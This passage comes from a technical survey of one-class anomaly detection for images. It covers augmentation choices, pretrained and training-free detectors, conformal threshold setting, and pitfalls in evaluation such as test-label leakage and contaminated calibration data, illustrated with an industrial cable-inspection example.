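Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that Deep SVDD received more marks on average than the other methods, but the classifier with slide labels is ahead in these totals. The experts also disagreed widely. Of the 100 cells that this classifier selected on one slide, the cytologist marked 25 and the cytotechnologist marked 93. On the first malignant slide, neither expert marked any of the cells that Deep SVDD selected. The methods also selected worrying but benign cells on healthy slides, for example where there was strong inflammation.

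The study gives clinics reason to try a one-class method when malignant cells are extremely rare, and to keep using slide labels when they are more common. It gives little reason to expect that methods will rank the same on cells as they do on photographs of animals and vehicles.

### Choosing alterations

The developer can train the network to ignore an alteration, by treating the altered image as the same as the original, or to notice it, by treating the altered image as a different one. The network should learn to ignore changes that good products go through anyway, such as small differences in lighting, and to notice changes that a good product never shows.

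Tack and colleagues propose a check that needs only normal images. They train a plain contrastive network, alter normal images, and measure how well the network's anomaly score separates the altered images from the originals. The table shows this for six alterations on CIFAR-10, along with how well real abnormal images are detected when training treats altered images as different from the originals or as the same. Plain contrastive learning without these alterations scored 87.9%. All values are AUROC in percent.

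| Alteration | Altered against normal images | Detection, treated as different | Detection, treated as the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 85.2 | 94.3 | 76.5 |
| Shuffled tiles | 83.8 | 90.7 | 73.1 |
| Blanked-out rectangle | 79.5 | 88.5 | 84.3 |
| Blur | 76.0 | 89.2 | 88.0 |
| Random noise | 74.4 | 89.3 | 85.5 |
| Edge filter | 69.2 | 88.3 | 85.0 |

The check identifies the two most useful alterations but is less reliable among the other four. Of those, it ranks the blanked-out rectangle first, although blur and noise help more. It also shows when the normal class already contains an alteration. Tack and colleagues used photographs of textures as the normal class and textiles as the abnormal class. A rotated texture usually looks like any other texture, so rotation did not stand out in the check, and training with it made detection worse. Random noise did stand out, and training with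 it improved detection.

The developer of a cable inspection system might start by pasting on patches and strips about the size of the faults that matter, then check that none of the results could pass for a good cable. If the abnormal inputs would be different objects, rotating the normal images is a better first choice, provided the normal objects have a usual way up. For data with no obvious way to alter it, such as sensor readings, DROCC is an option if there are enough normal examples to cover their variation.

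The check doesn't measure whether an alteration resembles the faults that will occur. If a factory photographs all its products the same way up, a rotated product is easy to recognise, so rotation would probably pass the check with a high score. But the network could learn to recognise rotated products without learning anything about damage. In the industrial tests by Li and colleagues, rotation prediction worked well on toothbrushes and less well on capsules, although both always lie the same way in the pictures.

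## Starting from features pretrained on other data

Artificial abnormal inputs teach a network only about the alterations that the developer thought of. A network pretrained on other images, usually ImageNet's more than one million photographs, is another source of information about what lies outside the normal class. Such a network has to keep many properties of an image to recognise 1,000 kinds of object, and some of those properties may separate normal inputs from abnormal ones. Its features therefore have a good chance of dispersion from the start, but nothing guarantees closeness for the normal class. Researchers disagreed about how far to trust these features when the pretraining images are unrelated to the task.

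### Compacting one class while classifying others

Perera and Patel tried three simple ways of applying an ImageNet-pretrained AlexNet to their chair photographs. The pretrained features, left unchanged, did not separate ordinary chairs from odd ones well enough. Training the network to tell ordinary chairs from ImageNet photographs gave ordinary and odd chairs similar features, because an odd chair is much more like an ordinary chair than like a typical ImageNet picture. Training on ordinary chairs alone caused the collapse to zero weights.

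Their own method trains on the normal class and on a labelled reference dataset at the same time. For a batch of *n* normal images whose output vectors $x_i$ have *k* entries, the compactness loss is

$$l_C=\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|x_i-m_i\|^2,$$

where $m_i$ is the mean of the other vectors in the batch. This equals the variance of the batch times a constant. The descriptiveness loss $l_D$ is the ordinary classification loss on the reference dataset, and the network minimises $l_D+0.1\,l_C$. Only the last four layers change, and training converges in about two passes through the normal images. The detector then stores the features of 40 normal images and scores a new image by its distance to the nearest of them.

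The descriptiveness loss heavily penalizes total collapse. If every image had the same features, the network could only guess among the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and its classification loss would be at least log 1000, or 6.9. Partial collapse is penalized much less. The network could map all chairs, normal and abnormal, to one point and still classify dogs and flowers correctly, so good performance on the reference classes does not guarantee dispersion for abnormal inputs.

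The table shows average AUROC in percent for VGG16, a deeper network than AlexNet, with the same nearest-neighbour rule throughout.

| Normal class | Unchanged features | Trained against ImageNet as the second class | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chairs, cars and other objects, against odd ones | 84.7 | 84.8 | 95.6 |
| One of 40 object classes in Caltech 256, against the other 255 | 89.7 | 90.2 | 98.1 |
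| Face of a phone's owner, against other users | 74.8 | 68.7 | 81.0 |

Schlachter and colleagues objected that a suitable reference dataset is hard to find, and that the boundary is only sure to be tight if the reference data are closely related to the abnormal inputs. The phone results support this for the two-class approach, which did worse than unchanged features. The objection is less convincing against joint training, which still gained 6 points on faces. Perera and Patel also replaced ImageNet with photographs of places or of flowers, neither of which resembles odd objects such as chairs. The AUROC on odd objects fell from 95.6% to 91.8% with places and 93.0% with flowers, but unchanged features from networks pretrained on the same photographs reached only 80.9% and 82.8%. A varied reference dataset helps even if it doesn't resemble the abnormal inputs.

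### Unchanged features on CIFAR-10

In their 2019 comparison, Schlachter and colleagues also ran an OC-SVM on features from VGG19, another network pretrained on ImageNet. The AUROC on CIFAR-10 averaged 53.7%, slightly below the 55.8% of an OC-SVM on raw pixels. This result made ImageNet features look useless for one-class classification.

Later results suggest that conclusion was wrong. In 2020 Sohn and colleagues measured 80.0% with a ResNet-50, a newer ImageNet network, using either an OC-SVM or density estimation. The pretrained features that Chong and colleagues used also did far better than chance. The earlier failure therefore probably came from the set-up, possibly from the kernel width, which for the pixel detector was one divided by the number of features. That kernel is too narrow if two normal images typically differ by three units per feature, because their similarity is then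 only $e^{-9}$, about 0.0001.

Even at 80.0%, pretrained features did worse than features trained from scratch. The contrastive method with rotated copies beat them on all five datasets that Sohn and colleagues used, by 12.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on cats and dogs. In 2020 a developer could still reasonably prefer to train on normal images alone.

### Fine-tuning for closeness

The baseline in *PANDA* (Reiss, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) takes the features just before the last layer of a large ResNet pretrained on ImageNet. It scores an image by its average distance to the nearest normal images. They report that this already beat more complicated methods. They then adapted the pretrained features by minimising the Deep SVDD loss.

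This fine-tuning improves the features at first and ruins them later. As a simplified example, suppose a pretrained network has two features, *a* times a cable's position and *b* times the length of bare wire it detects. Among good cables, position has a variance of 1, and reflections give the wire reading a variance of 0.01. The closeness loss is then $a^2+0.01b^2$, and gradient descent shrinks each weight exponentially, at a rate proportional to the variance of its input. By the time *a* has fallen to 2% of its starting value, *b* is still at 96%, so training has removed most of the irrelevant variation and kept most of the sensitivity to damage. After a hundred times as many steps, *b* has also fallen to 2%, and most of that sensitivity is gone.

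In this linear case the ranking is preserved even then, because *a* has shrunk even more. Nothing guarantees this in a deep network, since the same weights serve many features and the bias terms let the network output the centre for every input. Reiss and colleagues tracked the distances on one CIFAR-100 class. All images moved towards the centre, but the distance of the abnormal images relative to the average distance of the training images first rose and then collapsed. AUROC rose and fell with that relative distance. They stress that features can lose useful distinctions well before every input maps to the same point.

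They propose three remedies.

- **A fixed number of passes.** Training stops after, for example, 15 epochs on CIFAR-10.
- **A separate stopping point for each image.** The detector saves the network every five epochs. It divides the new image's distance from the centre by the average training distance at each checkpoint, and the largest ratio is the anomaly score. If a damaged cable's ratios are 3, 7.5 and 1, its score is 7.5.
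- **A penalty on moving important weights.** The loss becomes
$$\sum_i\|\psi(x_i)-c\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j F_j(\theta_j-\theta_j^*)^2,$$
where $\psi$ is the network, $\theta_j$ and $\theta_j^*$ are the pretrained and current values of weight *j*, and $F_j$ is the average squared gradient of the ImageNet loss with respect to that weight. Weights that matter for ImageNet classification move least.

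PANDA reached 96.2% on CIFAR-10, against 90.1% for the best earlier method in its comparison. During fine-tuning, it needs reference images only to compute $F_j$, whereas joint training has to keep about 50,000 of them. Reiss and colleagues also found that the adaptation step in the original Deep SVDD, with its autoencoder features, did no better than whitening, which rescales the principal components to equal variance. This suggests that much of PANDA's advantage comes from its pretrained features.

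Contrastive learning is a natural alternative to the closeness loss, but *Mean-Shifted Contrastive Loss for Anomaly Detection* (2021) found that the standard version is a poor way to adapt pretrained features. It measures angles from the origin. Normal images of one class already point in similar directions, and the loss pushes them apart. The proposed fix subtracts the centre *c* of the normal features before measuring angles:

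$$\theta(x)=\frac{\phi(x)-c}{\|\phi(x)-c\|}.$$

For example, take two normal images on the unit circle, each 5 degrees from the centre *c* but on opposite sides. They are 10 degrees apart when measured from the origin, so the standard loss pushes them far apart. Measured from *c*, they are already 175 degrees apart, so a loss that uses this angle moves them little. The normal class can therefore stay compact while the network learns to distinguish its members.

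The table shows how the average AUROC on the CIFAR-10 one-versus-rest test has changed. Its last two rows are a detector with a random centre, explained below, and the 2025 method of Park and colleagues. GeneralAD, the method closest to theirs in performance on CIFAR-10, builds on the DINOv2 network.

| Year | Use of pretrained network | AUROC, % |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | VGG19 unchanged, OC-SVM | 53.7 |
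| 2020 | ResNet-50 unchanged, OC-SVM | 80.0 |
| 2020 | ResNet fine-tuned for closeness (PANDA) | 96.2 |
| 2021 | Fine-tuned with the mean-shifted loss | 97.2 |
| 2023 | ResNet-152 unchanged, one new layer trained towards a random centre | 93.9 |
| 2025 | Distillation into two student networks | 99.3 |

### Why the centre can be random

PANDA and Deep SVDD place the centre at the average of the initial features. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Optimization Objective of One-Class Classification for Anomaly Detection*, argue that almost any centre will do if its length is small. They start from SVDD without slack, with $z_i$ for the features of normal image *i*:

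$$L=R^2-\sum_i\alpha_i\left(R^2-\|z_i-c\|^2\right).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to *R* to zero gives $\sum_i\alpha_i=1$. In ordinary SVDD the data are fixed and *c* can move, and setting the derivative with respect to *c* to zero gives $c=\sum_i\alpha_i z_i$, so the centre must be a weighted average of the data. In the deep version *c* is fixed and the features move. Gao and colleagues conclude that training ends either with all weights at zero or with the same equation satisfied because the features have moved to *c*. The centre therefore does not have to come from the data.

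Their argument from the derivative with respect to the weights is loose, because setting that derivative to zero does not imply that equation for a general network. The equation follows exactly from setting the derivative with respect to a last-layer bias to zero, and the layer they train has a bias.

The length of *c* matters because of what happens to angles. Substituting the equation back into *L* gives

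$$L=\sum_i\alpha_i\|z_i\|^2-\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\|z_i\|\|z_j\|\cos\theta_{ij},$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between two feature vectors. If all the vectors have roughly the same length *r*, this simplifies to

$$L\approx r^2\Big(1-\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\cos\theta_{ij}\Big).$$

Near the end of training, *r* is about the length of the centre *c*. For two equally weighted images 10 degrees apart, the loss is 0.0076 if *r* = 1 and 0.49 if *r* = 8. A long centre therefore pulls the images much more strongly towards equal angles, and Gao and colleagues argue that the network then also stops distinguishing abnormal images whose angle to the normal ones was small. This last step is more intuition than proof, particularly since their optimiser, Adam, largely cancels the effect of the gradient's overall size.

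In the experiments, the detector freezes a pretrained network and trains one layer on top of it. With the centre's length fixed at 1, a centre taken from the average features, a Gaussian, a uniform distribution or a vector of equal entries gave an average AUROC between 93.86% and 93.93% on CIFAR-10, and between 98.93% and 99.00% on MVTec AD. Changing the length made a much larger difference.

| Length of the centre | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
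|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.9 | – | 94.0 | 94.1 | 93.8 | 91.3 |
| MVTec AD | 99.0 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 89.2 | – | – |

MVTec AD tolerates less because its faulty products look like sound ones. The average cosine similarity between normal and abnormal pretrained features is 0.61 on MVTec AD and 0.19 on CIFAR-10. Gao and colleagues suggest computing this similarity to choose the length, but that requires abnormal images. Their default of 1 is the safer choice for a developer who has none.

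A random centre does not prevent collapse, because the bias in the trained layer can reproduce any centre. The frozen network and short training (20 epochs on CIFAR-10) probably keep the detector useful. The choice of pretrained network matters far more than the centre. Replacing the ResNet-152 with a ResNet-18 lowered the CIFAR-10 score from 93.9% to 88.6%.

### Detectors that need no training

Recent detectors for industrial images use pretrained networks such as DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 without fine-tuning them. These networks learn from unlabelled images and produce a feature vector for each small patch of an image. Small faults stand out more in patch vectors than in one vector for the whole image.

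AnomalyDINO stores the DINOv2 vectors of all patches from the normal images. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) gives its score for a patch *p* as the cosine distance to the nearest stored patch,

$$\min_{q\in\mathcal M}\left(1-\frac{\langle p,q\rangle}{\|p\|\|q\|}\right),$$

where $\mathcal M$ is the set of stored patches. The image's score is the average over the 1% of patches with the highest distances.

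Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev (2026), in *SubspaceAD*, replace the stored patches with principal component analysis.

1. Run the normal images through the largest DINOv2 network and average each patch's vectors over seven middle layers. If there are only a few images, add 30 randomly rotated copies of each, except for products that have a fixed orientation.
2. Compute the mean $\mu$ of the patch vectors and keep the principal components that together explain 99% of the variance, as the columns of a matrix *C*.
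3. Score a new patch *x* by the part that these components cannot reproduce, $\|(x-\mu)-CC^\top(x-\mu)\|^2$.
4. Average the highest 1% of patch scores.

This rule needs less closeness than the others, because the normal features only have to lie close to a low-dimensional surface. Under map B, the good cables were so spread out that nearest-neighbour scoring failed. Their principal component is the position, so this rule gives a score of 0 to a good cable at any position and 9 to a cable with 3 mm of bare wire. When Lendering and colleagues kept all the components, no residual was left to score, and AUROC on MVTec AD fell from about 98% to below 50%.

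The table gives image-level AUROC in percent and includes WinCLIP for comparison. WinCLIP uses CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, to compare each image with the normal image and with text descriptions of normal and damaged products.

| Detector | MVTec AD, one normal image | MVTec AD, all normal images | VisA, one normal image | VisA, all normal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
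| WinCLIP | 93.1 | – | 83.8 | – |
| AnomalyDINO | 96.6 | 99.5 | 87.4 | 97.6 |
| SubspaceAD | 97.1 | 99.2 | 93.2 | 98.2 |

With all the normal images, the two DINOv2 detectors perform almost equally well, and SubspaceAD needs far less storage. With a single image, SubspaceAD does clearly better on VisA, though this may be partly because its network has 1.1 billion weights, against about 22 million for the AnomalyDINO version in the single-image tests. On MVTec AD's cables, SubspaceAD reaches 92.1% from one image and 93.5% from four. Park and colleagues reach 99.5% on cables with a single model trained on all the products.

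DINOv3 did not automatically improve on these results. *Unlocking Dense Vision Foundation Models for Training-Free Few-Shot Anomaly Detection* (Liu and Xu, 2026) reports that 32 of DINOv3's 1,024 dimensions carry 81% of the variance among normal patches and mostly encode a patch's position in the image. Liu and Xu grouped the patches to give each part of a product its own principal components, but the groups reflected location instead of appearance. With one normal image per product, the grouping lowered the average AUROC over MVTec AD and VisA from 94.0% to 91.1%.

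The remedy is to run DINOv3 on 12 images without objects, such as plain grey fields and smooth gradients, so that most of the variation in the features comes from position. The 32 main directions of that variation are then removed from all features. Grouping then raised the AUROC from 94.1% to 94.9%, and smoothing scores among similar neighbouring patches raised it to 95.4%. This improves closeness without abnormal images, because the developer knows in advance that position is irrelevant.

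Position and orientation matter for some products. In MVTec AD, a wrongly rotated transistor is a defect, and when Lendering and colleagues added rotated copies of the good transistors, the AUROC with one image fell from 96.6% to 89.1%. Even with the best pretrained features, the developer has to decide which variation is normal.

### Whether this is still training on normal data alone

None of these detectors trains on abnormal examples from its own task, unless the developer uses such examples to choose settings. But the pretrained network has learned from pictures of many other things, including the abnormal classes in the one-versus-rest test. ImageNet contains labelled photographs of dogs, cats, birds, trucks and ships, so when dogs are the normal class in CIFAR-10, an ImageNet network has already learned to tell them from most of the other nine classes.

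Perera and Patel saw this effect in their results. With American flags as the normal class and three other Caltech 256 classes as abnormal, the two-class VGG16 trained against ImageNet scored 99.7%, almost as much as joint training (99.9%). They attribute this result to ImageNet containing similar objects. They had removed the overlapping classes from the reference dataset, but the starting weights still came from all of ImageNet. A clean test would repeat the pretraining without those classes.

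The rise from 80.0% to 99.3% on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence about how well a detector handles truly unfamiliar inputs. The gap between 99.3% and the 94.3% that CSI reached when trained from scratch mainly reflects the value of extra information. Reiss and colleagues acknowledge that they leave open how well a detector could perform without any outside data.

Class overlap can't explain the industrial results, because ImageNet has no class for cut insulation or scratched metal. The pretrained networks must have learned more general properties of texture and shape, which transfer well enough to detect faults given a single normal image. But products such as bottles and screws are ordinary subjects for a photograph, so these results don't show that the features transfer to every kind of picture.

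Pretrained features give weaker results on images less like everyday photographs. *Pediatric Otoscopy Video Screening with Shift Contrastive Anomaly Detection* (2021) applied the mean-shifted loss to videos of children's ears. Normal and abnormal images still had similar features after training, because they differ much less than images of two kinds of object do. The paper added a loss that pushes altered normal images away from the centre, so the method again uses artificial abnormal inputs.

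Pretrained features can also fail on familiar subjects when the camera changes. Weatherly and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge*, tested DINOSaur, a training-free detector that compares each DINOv3 patch with stored normal patches from nearby positions and takes the largest distance as the image's score. They gradually distorted existing pictures of magnetic tiles, adding normal tiles to the memory at each of ten stages. DINOSaur averaged 92.8% under changes in colour and 89.1% under blur. When the tiles were increasingly rotated, shifted and warped, it scored 51.9%, and the five other detectors were also near chance.

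### When to train from scratch

For ordinary photographs and industrial products, pretrained features are the better starting point. On MVTec AD, both DINOv2 detectors beat the best version of CutPaste trained from scratch by about four points. The advantage matters most when normal images are scarce, because a few images are enough to fit principal components but not to train a network.

Training from scratch remains worthwhile when no pretrained network has seen similar data, as with many kinds of sensor reading, and when the developer has thousands of normal examples. It can also do about as well as using pretrained features on simple images. On Fashion-MNIST, PANDA scored 95.6% and the random-centre detector 95.4%, while Sohn and colleagues reached 95.8% by training a network to predict rotations and estimating the density of its features. The need to run on small devices is a weaker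 reason to train from scratch than it used to be, because DINOSaur's network has 21.6 million weights and processes an image in under 0.1 seconds on a small embedded computer.

A researcher who wants to know what a network can learn from normal data alone also has to train from scratch. For anyone building a detector, the practical course is to run a training-free detector first and use its score as the baseline a specially trained network has to beat. This comparison requires some abnormal images. A detector using very rich pretrained features can still miss faults that a narrower set of features would expose.

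## Setting the threshold and measuring the detector

Whichever features a developer uses, the detector outputs only a score, so the developer needs a threshold to decide whether each cable is abnormal. Normal examples are enough to set a threshold with a known false alarm rate, but not to estimate how many abnormal inputs the detector will miss.

### A threshold from held-out normal examples

Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) describe the standard procedure in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*. For the 224 good cable images in MVTec AD, it could look like this.

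1. Split the images at random into 180 for training and 44 for calibration.
2. Train the detector on the 180 images only.
3. Compute the anomaly scores of the 44 calibration images.
4. Give each new input *x* a conformal p-value. With *n* calibration images $x_i$ and anomaly score *s*, this is

$$p(x)=\frac{1+\text{number of calibration images with } s(x_i)\ge s(x)}{n+1}.$$

5. Raise an alarm if the p-value is at most $\alpha$, the false-alarm rate that the developer is willing to accept.

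With $\alpha$ = 5%, a cable triggers an alarm if its p-value is 1/45 or 2/45, meaning at most one calibration image scores at least as high. The threshold is therefore the second-highest calibration score. The calibration images must not have been used to train the detector. A nearest-neighbour rule, for example, gives every training image a distance of zero, so a threshold set from those scores would reject practically every new cable.

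If a new good cable comes from the same source as the 44 calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 45 scores. Two of those places trigger an alarm, so the false-alarm rate is 2/45, or 4.4%. This argument works for any detector. One that outputs random numbers would also have a false-alarm rate of 4.4%, but it would catch only 4.4% of the damaged cables.

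The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses an earlier result to show that the actual false-alarm rate varies between calibration sets, following a beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n+1-\ell$, where $\ell$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. With 44 images, there is about a 6% chance that the actual rate is above 10%. With 1,000 images, it will usually be between 3.6% and 6.4%. The paper also offers stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration images, this increases a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038, so the detector raises fewer alarms.

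A small calibration set also limits how strict the threshold can be, because with *n* calibration images no p-value can be lower than 1/(*n* + 1). With four images, the limit is 20%. A developer with few images can fit the detector several times, each time leaving out different images and using them for calibration. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that this uses the data better but gives weaker guarantees.

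### When the conditions change

The guarantee fails if new normal inputs differ from the calibration images. Thai and Nguyen (2026) measured this in *How Many Categories Are Enough?*, using a detector much like SubspaceAD with four normal images per product. They aimed for a false-alarm rate of 20%, the lowest that four images allow. When they added Gaussian noise to MVTec AD images, the actual rate was 34.1%, the worst result among their combinations of dataset and image corruption. On VisA, the rate was below 20%.

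AUROC may not reveal such a problem. If a dirty lens raises the scores of all cables by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but many more good cables exceed the old threshold. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) sets thresholds for a two-armed robot from successful runs alone. It lists hardware wear and sensor drift among the changes that weaken the guarantee, and suggests recalibrating during long deployments. In a cable factory, that would mean scoring a fresh batch of good cables after each change to the camera or the lighting.

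Thai and Nguyen also asked whether normal images of other products could make up for a lack of calibration images, but they had too few products to certify any threshold this way. Suppose that a borrowed threshold rejects every good item on a fifth of all products and works perfectly on the rest. The probability that randomly chosen products are all unaffected is 5.5% for 13 products and 4.4% for 14. A developer who wants to be 95% sure that the average false-alarm rate on a new product is at most 20% therefore needs at least 14 products, even if none of them shows a false alarm. The minimum is 29 products for a rate of 10% and 59 for a rate of 5%. MVTec AD has only 15 products, some of which the procedure needs for other steps, and taking more pictures of the same products would not help.

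### What happens when abnormal inputs are rare

Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are abnormal, and the detector catches 70% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It catches 70 abnormal inputs and raises 495 false alarms (5% of the 9,900 normal inputs), so only 12% of its alarms are real.

If the scores of normal and abnormal inputs follow Gaussian distributions with equal variance, this detector has an AUROC of 94%. The table shows how the same detector performs at stricter thresholds. The last column gives the smallest calibration set that allows each false-alarm rate.

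| False-alarm rate | Abnormal inputs caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Calibration examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70 | 495 | 12% | 19 |
| 1% | 44 | 99 | 31% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 18 | 10 | 64% | 999 |
| 0.01% | 6 | 1 | 86% | 9,999 |

The AUROC is 94% in every row, so a factory can't use it to tell which row is achievable or acceptable. It also stays at 94% if the share of abnormal inputs changes. If 5,000 of the 10,000 inputs were abnormal, the first row would have 3,500 real alarms and 250 false ones, so 93% of the alarms would be real. *Learning Discriminative and Generalizable Anomaly Detector for Dynamic Graph with Limited Supervision* (2026) explains that AUROC depends on false alarms only as a share of all normal inputs, and 5% looks small even when it amounts to thousands of alarms.

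In practice, the share of anomalies can be far below 1%. In *Diffuse to Detect* (2026), a study of chip testing, about 0.22% of the devices in one dataset and 0.12% in the other are anomalous. With the same 5% false-alarm rate and 70% detection, only about 3% of the alarms in the first dataset would be correct. Whether that is acceptable depends on the cost of re-inspecting flagged items. In the 10,000-input example, re-inspecting the 565 flagged items finds 70 of the 100 abnormal ones and costs much less than inspecting all 10,000.

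The area under the precision-recall curve reflects the rarity of abnormal inputs, because precision is the share of alarms that are real. But it is misleading on the one-versus-rest test, where 90% of the images are abnormal and random guessing scores 90%. Researchers have not settled on a replacement for AUROC. *Bounded AUKS* (2026) describes one proposed measure for industrial inspection, the share of good products accepted when the detector misses 2% of the bad ones.

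A developer who processes inputs in batches can control the share of false alarms directly with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The procedure sorts the *m* p-values in the batch, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest is at most $k\alpha/m$, and raises an alarm for those *k* inputs. Here $\alpha$ is the tolerated share of false alarms among all alarms. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure works with conformal p-values, again on average over calibration sets. To raise 50 alarms among 10,000 inputs with $\alpha$ = 10%, it needs 50 p-values of at most 0.0005, which requires at least 1,999 calibration examples. The procedure does not improve the detector itself, so the detector in the table could reach 90% real alarms only by missing about 96 of the 100 abnormal inputs.

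### How abnormal data get into "normal-only" results

A threshold can be set using normal images alone, but Schlachter and colleagues chose theirs for intra-class splitting on 20% of the test set, including abnormal images. Their 2019 paper reports AUROC, which requires no threshold. It also shows that the test AUROC peaks when about 10% of the normal images are treated as atypical, which is the share used in the main experiments. A developer who has only normal images from a new dataset could not make that comparison.

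Tuning on abnormal data can improve a baseline too. Ruff and colleagues tuned an OC-SVM on a tenth of the test images, and it tied with Deep SVDD on CIFAR-10 at 64.8%. The 2019 splitting paper lists a fixed kernel width and a fixed $\nu$ of 0.15 for its OC-SVM, which averaged 55.8%. Deep SVDD would be 9 points ahead of that baseline.

Two results suggest that tuning on abnormal images does not explain the whole gap. Ruff and colleagues chose the bandwidth for kernel density estimation using only normal images, and the method scored 64.9%, as high as the tuned OC-SVM. With birds as the normal class, the fixed OC-SVM scored 60.6% and the tuned one only 50.0%. If the 2019 experiment preprocessed the images differently, that could account for much of the gap. Nobody has run the two settings on identical inputs, so the effect of the tuning remains unknown.

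Choosing when to stop training is a less visible way to leak test labels. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) audited the code of detectors that look for abnormal graphs (networks of nodes and links). All 12 detectors in one benchmark trained only on normal graphs, but their code kept the version of the model with the best AUROC on the test set. The benchmark's paper disclosed that its settings came from a search on the test set. Among 14 other code bases, eight used test labels to choose the model or its settings, five did not, and one was unclear. Picking the version with the best test score raises the reported score even when the versions are equally good. If there are 20 such versions and chance shifts each measured AUROC independently by about one point, the best of them will look almost two points better than it is.

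Pretraining brings in abnormal data more openly. Hayashi, Cimr and colleagues (2024) found in *Critical Review for One-class Classification* that the top nine methods on the CIFAR-10 one-versus-rest test all used either pretrained networks or outlier exposure (training on another dataset as if it were abnormal). They argue that such methods should not compete with true one-class classifiers.

### Choosing settings without abnormal examples

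A detector's performance depends heavily on its settings. *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025) cites an earlier study in which different settings changed the performance of one autoencoder method by a factor of 37. *A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection* (2025) lists several ways to choose settings using only healthy data.

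- **Reconstruction error on held-out normal data.** This assumes that a model which reconstructs normal data well also detects anomalies well. An autoencoder that reconstructs everything well, including damaged cables, would win this comparison and detect nothing.
- **Artificial anomalies in the validation set.** The developer picks the model that best detects them, which works only if real anomalies resemble them.
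- **The most central model.** The developer trains many models and keeps the one that is most typical of the group. If most of the models share a weakness, the central one probably has it too.

Unlabelled data from the production line can help in choosing a model because they contain a few abnormal inputs, and *AUCp* (2026) proposes a pseudo-AUROC for this purpose. To see why such data could be enough, suppose we compare known normal images with an unlabelled mixture and treat the whole mixture as abnormal. If 10% of the mixture is abnormal, a detector with a true AUROC of 90% scores 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 50 = 54%, and one with a true AUROC of 80% scores 53%. The better detector still scores higher, but the difference shrinks from 10 points to one. With 1,000 images in each group, chance alone moves such a score by about 1.3 points, so the comparison needs a lot of data.

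*EntropyStop* (2024) uses the entropy of the losses on individual examples to decide when to stop training. On 47 tabular datasets, the entropy tended to be low when the AUROC was high. But the training data in these tests contained outliers, and the method has little information to use if all the training examples are normal.

*We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) concludes that existing label-free selection methods provide limited benefit. It suggests choosing settings on other datasets with similar kinds of data and anomalies. For example, a cable factory could tune its detector on hoses or ropes with known faults, then use the same settings on cables. Those settings might not work as well on cables, but choosing them this way doesn't use the faults in the final test.

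Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) take a similar approach in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, where several labelled classes are normal. They choose the training settings by classification accuracy on normal images, choose between scoring rules on a separate set of unfamiliar images, and use the test images only after making these choices. The first step has no direct equivalent in one-class classification, because there is no classification accuracy to measure.

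### Abnormal examples hidden in the normal data

A few of the images that a factory labels as good may show damaged cables. If these images are in the training set, closeness training pulls their features towards those of good cables, which makes similar damage harder to detect. If they are in the calibration set, they raise the threshold.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 calibration images show damaged cables, that the detector scores every damaged cable higher than every good one, and that $\alpha$ is 2%. A new cable triggers an alarm only if at most 19 calibration images score at least as high. A good cable never triggers one, because all 50 damaged cables score higher. But a new damaged cable must outscore at least 31 of those 50, so the detector catches only about 39% of new damaged cables, even though its ranking is perfect.

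Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) prove in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* that contamination keeps false alarms below the target as long as abnormal inputs tend to score higher than normal ones. They observed this on nine datasets. The guarantee can fail if the detector ranks abnormal inputs as more normal than normal ones, as the OC-SVM did when automobiles were the normal class.

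Deleting the highest calibration scores is risky because some may belong to normal examples. If the developer in the example deletes the top 100 images, 50 of them are good cables, and the false-alarm rate rises from the intended 2% to about 7%. Bashari and colleagues instead have a person label the highest-scoring images, perhaps 50 of them, and remove only the abnormal ones. In their experiments, this improved detection most when the target false-alarm rate was low and the calibration set contained few abnormal examples. Labeling 50 cable images takes a few minutes, so a factory has little reason to skip it.

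Alnofaie (2026) proposes a bounded loss for the training set in the doctoral dissertation *Robust Deep Learning One-Class Classification*. With the squared distance that Deep SVDD uses, the gradient with respect to distance is five times as large for an example 5 units from the centre as for one 1 unit away. With a bounded loss such as $1-\exp(-d^2/2)$, where *d* is the distance, the gradient at 5 units is almost zero. Alnofaie reports better detection, particularly in contaminated data. But the loss reduces the influence of any distant example, whether it is a damaged cable or a rare but sound one. The soft boundary in Deep SVDD has the same limitation.

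Contamination also affects the finished model in detectable ways. Hayashi, Fujita and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-classification of one-class classification models using ranking correlation and nearest neighbor*, trained one-class models on network traffic containing from 0% to 100% attacks, in steps of 10%. They could recognise all 400 models trained on clean data from the way the models ranked a common set of inputs. To use this method, a developer would need a collection of models with known contamination for comparison. In practice, the share of abnormal examples may also be far below 10%, the lowest nonzero level tested.

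### Recognising the dataset instead of the abnormality

Even a carefully separated test set can give a misleading score if it contains the same kinds of abnormal input that the developer used earlier. In *Dataset identity, not novelty* (October 2026), Lee and Kang measured this effect for detectors that read the features of a classifier trained on many labelled classes. Researchers often fit such detectors on images from an abnormal dataset and test them on other images from the same dataset. This rules out memorising individual images, but the detector can still learn what that dataset looks like.

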